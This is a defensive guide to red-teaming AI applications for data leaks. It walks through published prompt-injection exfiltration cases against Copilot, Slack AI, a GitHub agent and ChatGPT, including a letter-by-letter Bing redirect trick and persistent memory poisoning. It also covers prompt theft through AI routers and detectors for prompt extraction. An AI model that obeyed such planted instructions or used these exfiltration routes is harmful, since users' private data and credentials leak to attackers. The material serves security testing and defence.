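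GitHub couldn't fix this with a patch, because its code worked as designed and the agent misused legitimate access. Invariant Labs recommends giving agents access only to the repositories they need, or limiting them to one repository per session. The one-repository limit would have stopped the demonstration, since the agent read a public repository and then a private one. Users can also check each action before approving it, but DevClass's *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that the researchers suspect many users choose "always allow" instead.

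### Seven weaknesses in ChatGPT

OpenAI designed ChatGPT to limit attacks that place instructions in web pages. According to Tenable's *HackedGPT*, published in November 2025, ChatGPT passes web pages to a second model, SearchGPT. SearchGPT can't see the user's chat history or the personal details that ChatGPT remembers between conversations, so an instruction on a web page can't make it reveal them.

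Tenable got around this separation by having SearchGPT pass the attack on to ChatGPT. A planted instruction made SearchGPT end its summary of a page with further instructions. The summary became part of the conversation, and ChatGPT followed those instructions when the user sent another message. A display bug let the researchers hide the instructions from the user.

ChatGPT then had to send the data out. OpenAI checks web addresses before ChatGPT displays them, but the check always passed addresses at Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Bing's search results use Bing addresses that redirect to other sites. An attacker can't add a stolen word to one of these addresses, so the researchers created a page for each letter of the alphabet and had Bing index them. ChatGPT could then spell out private information by loading the matching pages one letter at a time.

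Three of the seven findings are ways of delivering the instructions. An attacker could post them in a blog comment, put them on a website that ChatGPT finds in a search, or send the user a link that opens ChatGPT and submits a prompt automatically. The remaining finding is a way to make the leak persist. ChatGPT saves to its memory an instruction to leak data in every later reply, including those in new conversations.

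Tenable's researchers tested ChatGPT with blogs and websites they built themselves, and they describe working out its behaviour by experiment. They mention no automated attacker. Tenable says it worked with OpenAI to fix some of the flaws, and that several still worked after ChatGPT moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5. It demonstrates the blog-comment leak on GPT-5, but the persistent version only on GPT-4o.

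### What a tester would have needed

None of the four accounts reports a scan run through the chat window, so the last row of the table is inferred. Elsewhere, "inferred" marks an answer that the finders didn't test or state.

| | EchoLeak | Slack AI | GitHub | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of something the assistant reads | Yes, an email | Yes, a channel message | Yes, an issue | Yes, a web page or comment |
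| Several accounts | An employee's account and an outside mailbox | Two accounts in one workspace | One would do, but a second shows that a stranger can attack (inferred) | One, plus a website (inferred) |
| Sight of tool calls | Helpful but not essential (inferred) | No (inferred) | Yes, or a check of the public repository (inferred) | Helpful for telling the two models apart (inferred) |
| Knowledge of how links and images load | Yes | Yes, for links | No (inferred) | Yes |
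| Could a scan through the chat window find it? (inferred) | Only the gap in the link filter | Only that Slack AI will put data in a link | No | Only the gap in the address check |

A chat-only scan could have found parts of three of these leaks. For example, a tester could have asked Copilot to write a link to an external image in many formats and noticed that some got past the filter. garak's exfiltration probes look for this kind of output. But the result would have seemed minor without evidence that a stranger's email could trigger it and that the browser would send the request. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* analyses the flaw as a chain of bypasses, and a platform that tests each safeguard separately can miss the damage those bypasses allow in combination.

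A platform could also run the whole attack and fail to detect that it had worked. The GitHub agent put the private data in a pull request, so its reply to the user could look harmless. ChatGPT's reply contained a series of Bing addresses, none of which included the stolen word. Searching the replies for an exact match to a canary would have missed both leaks. The tester would have had to check the public repository to find the GitHub leak and decode the order of the page requests to find the ChatGPT one.

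Automated attackers such as GPT-Red can write the planted text. But GPT-Red's arena came with mailboxes, tools and success checks, and someone would have to build these for Copilot or Slack before an attacker model could be used on them.

Suppose Larkfield lets its assistant search customer reviews. A scan through the chat window would test only what the person typing can do. To test for a leak like Slack's, the engineers would have to post a hostile review from one test account, then log in with another and ask about the kettle. They would then check the reply, the tool calls and every address the browser tried to open.

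### Cases that nobody publishes

Two more leaks became public in 2026, and neither is documented as having been found by an automated platform. Willison (2026) describes how Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email users at their own addresses without approval and leak their data when those emails loaded images. He also reports that researchers used Claude's web-fetching tool to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links in the pages it fetches.

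Anthropic paid no reward for the Claude report, saying it had already found the flaw internally. If so, the flaw became public only because outsiders found it too. It is also unclear from Anthropic's statement whether a person or a program made the internal discovery.

Published cases over-represent striking leaks because researchers gain little from publishing ordinary ones. A security company gets attention for the first zero-click attack on a famous product, while a developer whose nightly scan catches a password in a system prompt removes the password without reporting the leak. So the four main cases, three of which mention no automated tool, can't show what share of all leaks such tools find or how many routine leaks platforms caught before release.

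Automated tools can find leaks in real products, as HouYi did when it obtained Writesonic's prompt. EchoLeak doesn't show that Microsoft's own platform, PyRIT, failed, because Ravia doesn't say whether Microsoft had used it on Copilot with planted emails and a record of the browser's requests.

Aim, Invariant Labs and PromptArmor also had a commercial reason to stress the danger, since each recommended its own protection or monitoring products after describing the flaw it found. The patches from Microsoft and Slack are good evidence that those two flaws were real, but weaker evidence that ordinary users faced much risk from them.

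### Two million seeded prompts

An application can leak a prompt even if the model reveals nothing, because each of the other companies that handle the prompt on its way to the model may be able to read all of it. A developer may use a router such as OpenRouter, which passes each request to a company that runs the chosen model, and some requests also go through a reseller.

Between July and November 2026, HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos, tested what happens to prompts on these routes. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that his team sent nearly two million prompts containing canaries. According to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*, each prompt carried a web address, a fake login and an access key for an empty Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud account.

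A working AWS key suited this test because a thief has to contact AWS to use it, and the account's owner can see the attempt. With a random string, the researchers couldn't have seen where a thief stored it. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* explains that Moore sent each secret in only one request to one provider, so any use of it pointed to the request that had leaked.

Someone used the planted credentials from at least three hosting providers. In the largest theft, attackers took about 200 AWS keys in the second half of October, according to Under30CEO. UA.News reports that the attackers tried some of these keys within hours, looked for stored files and passwords, and attempted to turn on AI models at the account owner's expense. Across the experiment, attackers used planted keys to send tens of thousands of requests to AWS. The providers didn't know about the thefts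 until Dragos told them.

If every prompt carried a key, 200 stolen keys would be about 0.01% of the total. This is a minimum, because thieves may have copied other prompts without trying the keys. It is also a poor guide to any one customer's risk, since the thefts were concentrated at a few providers. Larkfield sends its courier key with every request, so a thief at one of those providers could get the key by copying a single request.

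Moore also sent identical requests to the same model through different resellers. People used the secrets sent through some resellers but not others, which points to the reseller as the source of the leak. Cybernews reports that several resellers could view and keep customers' prompts with ordinary logging features.

Other prompts leaked despite their privacy settings. UA.News reports that systems at a Chinese AI laboratory opened the planted addresses from more than half of the requests sent to its models between July and October. For requests marked "no data collection" or "zero data retention", the share was about two-thirds. The higher share doesn't show that the settings made visits more likely, because those requests may have taken different routes.

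A visit to an address is weaker evidence of misuse than an attempt to use a key, because software that checks for abuse might open links automatically. This explains some visits better than others. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* reports that someone in China opened one address 24 days after Dragos sent it, and that several other devices opened it later. According to Cybernews, one link ended up in a company's internal chat.

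### Why replies can't reveal these leaks

No test of a model's answers could have found these leaks. If two providers run the same model with the same settings and one saves a copy of every prompt, a tester can't tell them apart by their replies, because saving a copy doesn't change the model's input. Even a thousand clean replies would only limit how often the model reveals a secret under similar attacks, not how often somebody copies it along the way.

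UA.News reports that a provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model ran, so those requests had no reply to test. Moore took this as a sign that the thief was copying requests where they entered the provider's system.

The NEVAN audit also went through OpenRouter, but its canary couldn't have revealed such a theft. The canary was a code that didn't unlock anything, so stealing it would have left no sign. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues used the same code for every model, so they couldn't have traced a theft.

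### How the providers explained their leaks

In late November OpenRouter said that nobody had breached its own systems. It removed three providers and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, the connections through which providers offer their models. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts*, citing OpenRouter's statement, names the three as Together AI, Phala and Novita. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* says that OpenRouter hadn't named them, but confirms that all three companies published disclosures.

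ENTER.CO summarises their explanations:

- Together AI said that an AI coding agent had exposed a GitHub credential, which let an outsider download stored samples of prompts from June and July.
- Phala said that an attacker had broken into a server handling requests for a DeepSeek model on 21 and 22 October, and possibly until 8 November.
- Novita said that a routing mistake had sent some requests to the model developer MiniMax between 28 May and 11 November.

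Novita describes a mistake rather than a break-in, so the three providers that OpenRouter removed may not be the three where Dragos found stolen credentials. The explanations also call for different fixes. Deleting stored prompts would have protected Together AI's customers but wouldn't have stopped an attacker copying requests as they arrived at Phala.

Cybernews' *Millions could be exposed as AI chatbots spill data* describes an unprotected server belonging to Vyro AI, which makes chatbot and image apps. The server exposed 116 gigabytes of logs, including users' prompts and tokens that could give access to their accounts. Researchers found the server on the open internet without sending a prompt to any model.

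The other case has less support because it rests on the word of one researcher, Chaofan Shou. *Исследователь купил 6 ТБ данных Anthropic Claude с китайского LLM-маршрутизатора* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports his claim that he found working credentials for Chinese companies and government bodies in six terabytes of session data from a Chinese LLM router. However, Dragos later detected the same kind of leak with its own planted keys.

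FINOS's *Data Leakage Prevention and Detection*, guidance from an open-source foundation for financial firms, had already described seeding prompts with canaries as a way to detect leaks from hosted models. OpenRouter now plans to use Dragos's method permanently to check whether providers leak prompts or forward them elsewhere. The method detects a leak only if someone uses the planted secret, so a provider that stores prompts against its own policy but never acts on them would still pass.

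## Choosing a platform and acting on its findings

A company's choice of red-teaming platform determines which leaks it can find. A tool that checks only the model's replies would have missed the thefts on OpenRouter and the GitHub agent's pull request. Professional bodies and vendors publish plenty of advice on choosing a platform. It reflects the considered judgement of professional AI testers, but they have seldom tested the advice itself, so a buyer should check it against the experiments where possible.

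### OWASP's criteria for vendors and tools

In February 2026 OWASP published a guide to choosing red-teaming vendors and tools, which it says should help buyers distinguish meaningful testing from superficial products that only try jailbreaks. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026) summarises the guide's good and bad signs, but doesn't mention any trial of whether buyers who follow the guide find more leaks.

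The guide names three routes by which simple chatbots leak sensitive data: conversation history, retrieval and weak access controls. A vendor that only asks Larkfield's assistant for its system prompt tests none of them. Results from earlier experiments and cases support several of the signs:

| Good sign | Poor sign | Related evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable attacks over several turns | Claims of one-click testing or complete coverage | Mixed: most NEVAN captures took a single message |
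| Custom tests that produce new findings | A stock list of jailbreaks sold as original work | PromptGuard stopped every handwritten attack but none of LeakAgent's |
| Tests of tool calls and actions | Tests of the model's output alone | The GitHub agent leaked data through a pull request |
| A person verifies serious findings | Scores that nobody can reproduce or explain | garak's default evaluators matched the reference verdict 72% of the time |

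The sign about human verification is too narrow for leak testing because it covers only findings that the platform has already rated as serious. If the evaluator misses a leak, the test is recorded as a pass, so Larkfield should also ask whether anyone reads a sample of the passes.

According to Help Net Security, vendors should also, under the guide, keep logs that let a buyer replay an attack step by step, and disclose how long they store prompts and replies, who can see them, and whether another model company receives them. A vendor that gives vague answers could become a new source of leaks.

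The penetration-testing firm usd, in *OWASP “Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0”* (2026), finds the guide solid but too general. It objects to dividing applications into "simple" and "advanced", because a simple chatbot may still handle sensitive data and trigger actions. Larkfield's assistant fits that description. The firm also says the guide gives automated tools too much prominence and neglects the websites and servers around the model. The Open WebUI flaw supports the complaint about neglected servers. The complaint about automation may be fair too, but usd has a commercial interest in making it because it sells manual testing.

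### What the product survey adds

OWASP followed the criteria with a survey of products, *AI Security Solutions Landscape For AI and Agentic Red Teaming Q2 2026* (2026), dated 9 April. A companion OWASP survey, *AI Security Solutions Landscape for Agentic AI Q2 2026* (2026), uses suggestions from industry and the community to list open-source and commercial products by the stage of development they serve and the threats they cover. Such a list helps a buyer draw up a shortlist, but it doesn't measure how many leaks each product finds or how often its evaluator is wrong.

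Vendors also help to shape and publicise these surveys. In *OWASP Q2 2026 AI Update*, Modalavalasa (2026) explains why it matters that OWASP now treats red teaming as a separate category. He contributes to the OWASP project and works for Straiker, which appears in all three surveys OWASP published that quarter. He discloses both facts, but Larkfield should still treat a listing as a reason to arrange a trial, and test each shortlisted product on the same site with the same planted secrets.

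### How the threat model limits the test

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University examined 23 red-teaming resources, 18 of which could run tests directly against a target. Its analysis starts from the threat model, which describes the system, its weaknesses and the people who might trigger them. CSET argues that every tool has a threat model built in, through the data it supplies and the kinds of access it supports. It compares a red team to people hired to break into a bank. Lockpicks help them test the doors, but not whether an employee would open the vault for a plausible stranger.

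Larkfield needs at least three threat models, and each requires different equipment:

| Person | How the leak happens | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| A customer who wants a neighbour's address | Quotes the neighbour's order number | Two accounts and a record of database calls |
| A worried kettle owner | Asks an honest question, and the search returns the recall memo | Ordinary questions and a list of internal documents |
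| An outsider | Hides an instruction in a product review | A way to post reviews and a record of the browser's requests |

A tool built around hostile messages would probably never send the kettle owner's question. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes how the company's testers imitate both attackers and ordinary users who run into a failure by accident.

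CSET places tools on a range from benchmarks, which are convenient but have a fixed threat model, to harnesses, for which testers supply their own data and code. It gives garak as an example of a benchmark and Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, as an example of a harness. The benchmark description fits garak's stored prompts better than its newer adaptive probes, so the threat model of a garak scan now depends partly on which probes the tester switches on. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* identifies weaknesses in how PyRIT, a harness, tracks an agent's state and analyses its behaviour over long periods, so a tester could miss an instruction that an agent saves one day and follows a week later.

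More than half of the tools that CSET could run tests with used a model as judge. CSET found no tool that explicitly supported human scoring, and nothing in the tools' documentation about how reliable the scores were. It found the tools through contacts among red-teamers, so the proportions may not hold for the whole market. Larkfield should still make sure that the tool it chooses exports every prompt and reply, because its staff will probably have to do the human scoring outside the tool.

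### A testing programme for Larkfield

Larkfield's engineers first plant canaries throughout the test site, including one in place of the courier's key. They then feed the evaluator a dummy reply containing each canary to confirm that it raises an alarm. In the live prompt, they could add a decoy key to an empty cloud account, as Dragos did, to detect thefts that don't show up in the replies.

The rest of the programme has four parts:

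| When | Test | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| After every change | 40 stored prompts, five times each | Rare leaks and new techniques |
| Before a release | Adaptive attacks, up to 2,000 messages | Goals that nobody gave the attacker |
| After either scan | A person reads alarms and a sample of passes | Rare mistakes among the passes |
| Before launch, then after changes to data access or tools | Manual tests of data access and tool use | Flaws outside the agreed scope |

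A change means a new model version, an edited prompt, a different filter, more documents or wider permissions for a tool. The short battery takes 200 messages and is meant to catch changes that make leaks much more likely. If a stored prompt now works one time in five, five independent attempts have a 67% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8⁵). If it works one time in fifty, the chance is only about 10%.

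The engineers should run the battery through the same filters, tools and permissions that customers use, as OWASP's *AI security testing* recommends. The guidance also advises pairing each attack with a way to detect whether it succeeded. One of its examples pairs a request for John's phone number with a search for any series of digits, which would also flag an order number or Larkfield's own phone number. It would be better to search for John's invented number.

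OWASP also recommends testing harmless inputs. Larkfield could add 50 ordinary questions about deliveries and refunds to each battery, because an assistant that refused every request would pass the leak tests without being useful to customers.

Before a release, an adaptive attacker works through a written list of goals, such as extracting the refund rules or another customer's address. OWASP advises testing single messages and long conversations separately. The engineers also plant a review containing hostile instructions. They first check that a customer's question retrieves the review, then whether the assistant follows the instructions. Without the first check, they could conclude that the model resisted the instructions when the search never retrieved the review.

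One engineer reads 200 randomly chosen passes and, if there are fewer than about 100 alarms, every alarm. If none of the 200 passes contains a missed leak, probably fewer than 1.5% of all passes do. In a scan with 2,000 passes, that could still mean up to 30 missed leaks. The engineer should therefore also read a second batch of suspicious passes, made up of unusually long replies, replies in other languages, and refusals that include an explanation.

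For the manual tests, Larkfield hires someone who knows both web security and language models and gives them two customer accounts. The tester bypasses the model, calling the order lookup with another customer's number and asking the refund tool for more than £40. The tester also queries the document search with a customer's permissions. OWASP counts it as a failure if the search returns a forbidden document, even if the model doesn't use it. Finally, the tester deletes the kettle memo and checks that it is gone from the search index and that any stored copies are gone too.

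OWASP treats gaps in coverage as findings to report. If nobody had time to test the review page, the manager who approves the release should see that in writing.

### Ranking three findings

Suppose the programme produces three findings. The assistant readily recites an instruction to be cheerful and brief. It once revealed the courier's key, which was still live because somebody had forgotten to replace it on the test site. The order lookup returned a second invented customer's name and address.

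| Finding | Successful attempts | Possible harm | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompt wording | 120 of 200 | Little or none | Low |
| Live courier key | 1 of 2,000 | Depends on what the key opens | Cancel at once |
| Another customer's record | 3 of 2,000 | Exposure of a real person's address on the live site | Urgent: close the route the same day |

Ranking findings by attack success rate would put the cheerful instruction first and the key last. OWASP recommends weighing the severity of the harm against how likely an attacker is to send the input, and assuming that attackers already know the published attacks. It also warns against dismissing a rare result when the impact is high. An attacker needs only one success to copy a key, and can then use it without the assistant.

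The key comes first because Larkfield can cancel it in minutes. It may also be the most serious finding, depending on what the courier allows it to do. A key that lists every delivery exposes far more people than a single stolen record, but one that only tracks a parcel whose number the caller already knows is of little use to a thief. Larkfield can't take back the address in the customer record once a stranger has read it. The engineers should check the live site's logs for customers who looked up orders that weren't theirs, because the flaw may have existed before the test.

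Microsoft's testers usefully record the weakness behind a failure separately from its impact. The cheerful instruction and the key both leaked because the model recites its prompt, but the impacts of the two leaks are very different. The neighbour's record leaked because the lookup tool doesn't check who is asking.

### Matching each finding to a remedy

OWASP's first remedy for system prompt leakage is to keep sensitive data out of the prompt. Larkfield should cancel the courier's key before putting its replacement on the server. Deleting the old key from the prompt doesn't stop copies from working, and copies may survive in chat logs or with the model's provider. The engineers can verify the repair by checking that the courier rejects the old key and that no request to the model contains the new one.

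Adding the missing ownership check to the lookup tool's code fixes the customer record leak. Calling the tool directly with another customer's order number tests the fix more thoroughly than any number of conversations, because a conversation can end without a leak just because the model behaved well, even if the check still fails.

The cheerful instruction may not need fixing. If Larkfield considers other parts of its prompt commercially valuable, it can filter replies that reproduce them. Nayan and colleagues tested such a filter against PLeak and LeakAgent on four small open models. The filter reduced the rate at which the attacks recovered an intact copy of the prompt from 74–98% to 9–33%, but the recovered text still scored between 0.33 and 0.63 for similarity of meaning, where 1 is identical.

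### Detecting extraction attempts

In October 2026, Nayan and colleagues described their own defence, AdvGuard, which looks for extraction attempts in the user's messages and doesn't need the system prompt or the model's replies. They reasoned that a person extracting a prompt piece by piece sends many similar messages, even if each one looks innocent.

AdvGuard first sends each message to a small language model trained to recognise extraction requests, and blocks the message if the model gives it a risk score above 0.8. Otherwise, AdvGuard converts the message to a list of numbers that represents its meaning and links it to the most similar earlier message in the session if their similarity exceeds a threshold. The designers set that threshold by measuring how similar 10,000 harmless messages were to one another.

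Linked messages form a group, and the group's score is the sum of its links:

group score = *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₖ

Each *w* is the similarity between two linked messages. A group of 30 linked messages has 29 links, so with an average similarity of 0.8 it scores 23.2. Three related questions about a refund would score about 1.6. Once a group has 30 messages, a statistical test checks whether its score is unusually high compared with other groups.

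Someone repeatedly rewording a complaint letter can also get a high score. AdvGuard therefore passes suspicious groups of messages to a neural network that examines how the messages are linked, such as whether each follows from the last or many return to the same one. If the network classifies the group as an attack, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

The researchers mixed messages from four extraction methods with harmless ones, at a ratio of one to nine. AdvGuard caught between 91% and 100% of the hostile messages and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the harmless ones. They also put it between the two adaptive attackers and their targets and compared it with other defences:

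| Defence | What it does | Intact copies recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 74–98% |
| Sandwich | Repeats protective instructions around the user's message | 37–95% |
| Output filter | Removes prompt text from replies | 9–33% |
| Prompt obfuscation | Replaces the prompt with a version that is harder to extract | 1–14% |
| PromptKeeper | Detects a leak statistically and writes a new reply using a dummy prompt | 0–3% |
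| AdvGuard | Blocks suspicious messages | 1–9% |

PromptKeeper did slightly better than AdvGuard in seven of the eight combinations of attacker and model. But AdvGuard needs less access, which could matter to Larkfield because its model runs on someone else's servers.

### The cost of false alarms

A false alarm rate of 3.4% would affect many innocent customers at Larkfield. The rate comes from a test that mixed all four attacks with WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. One message in ten was hostile, and AdvGuard caught 98% of the attacks, but the published scores imply that about 24% of the messages it flagged were harmless. Larkfield's traffic would contain far fewer attacks, so a larger share of its flags would be false. With one hostile message in 1,000, AdvGuard would flag about 3,500 of every 100,000 messages, and roughly 3,400 of those would come from innocent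 customers. Some would lose the assistant for the rest of the session, perhaps halfway through a return.

Most of Larkfield's customers will send fewer than 30 messages, so only AdvGuard's first stage would check their messages. In one set of tests, that stage caught at least 95% of attacks and flagged no more than 1.2% of harmless messages. In another, it caught 69% of attacks and flagged 1.9%, 11.5% and 18.3% of harmless messages in three collections of conversations. Nayan and colleagues don't explain this difference, or how the complete system flagged only 3.2% of WildChat's harmless messages when its first stage, which can block a message by itself, flagged 18.3%.

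The tests also leave out several attacks that Larkfield might face. All the prompts were in English, but more than half of NEVAN's captures involved another language. AdvGuard can't connect messages from coordinated accounts, and it doesn't detect instructions hidden in documents or reviews. PLeak and LeakAgent adapted to the replies they received, but they weren't designed to evade AdvGuard.

Larkfield could run such a detector for a month without letting it block anything, then have someone read the flagged sessions. If most come from ordinary customers, the detector can still alert staff or slow down a suspicious session, which would harm an innocent customer much less than a ban.

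### Blocking only the reported prompts

Blocking the prompts in the report is the quickest response to a bad scan, but it doesn't fix the leak. Suppose 12 of Larkfield's 400 stored prompts obtain its refund rules, a rate of 3%. The engineers add those 12 to a blocklist, run the scan again and get 0%. The model still has the rules in its input and outputs them when a request is worded the right way. If the engineers wrote ten new versions of each blocked prompt, and 90 of the 120 worked, the weakness would be as easy to exploit as before.

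A trained filter can fail similarly, though less completely. Nayan and colleagues tested a newer version of Meta's PromptGuard on requests from several extraction methods. It caught about 95% of the requests from Zhang and colleagues' 2023 method but only about 35% of LeakAgent's.

Automatic rewording makes a retest harder to pass, but OWASP cautions against reading much into a pass. A system that resists simple variations is mainly protected against people who are playing around, because a determined attacker can use the same rewording tools as the tester. If a leak would have severe consequences, Larkfield should assume that a determined attacker will try.

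Larkfield can make its retest more reliable by giving the developers only half of the successful prompts. After the repair, the engineers send the withheld half and run an adaptive attacker from scratch. If only the prompts that the developers saw have stopped working, the developers have blocked those prompts without fixing the underlying leak.
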